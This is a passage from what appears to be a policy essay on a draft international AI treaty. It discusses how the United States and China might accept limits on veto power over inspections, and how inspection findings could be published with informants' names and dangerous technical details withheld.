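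The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, because they have the most advanced AI and would be letting smaller countries decide when to inspect it. A treaty that gave both countries vetoes could still reveal a lot about everyone's chips, while a stricter treaty that they didn't join would miss most of the dangerous work. But they might accept a narrower limit on their power. The draft already lets the Director-General make urgent changes to the rules alone for thirty days, after which the Council must approve them. Inspections could work in a similar way. The agency could start one on its own, and both Council members would have to agree to stop it.

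The draft's publication rules also favour the United States and China. The technical body must pass them everything it receives or generates, so either would learn what inspectors had found about its own data centres before most other members did. The treaty could instead require the agency to publish each finding after a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, with the accused government's reply attached. The agency would have to keep secret the names of informants and any technical details that could help someone build a dangerous model. Its staff should decide what to remove, because a government with that power could black out the whole report.
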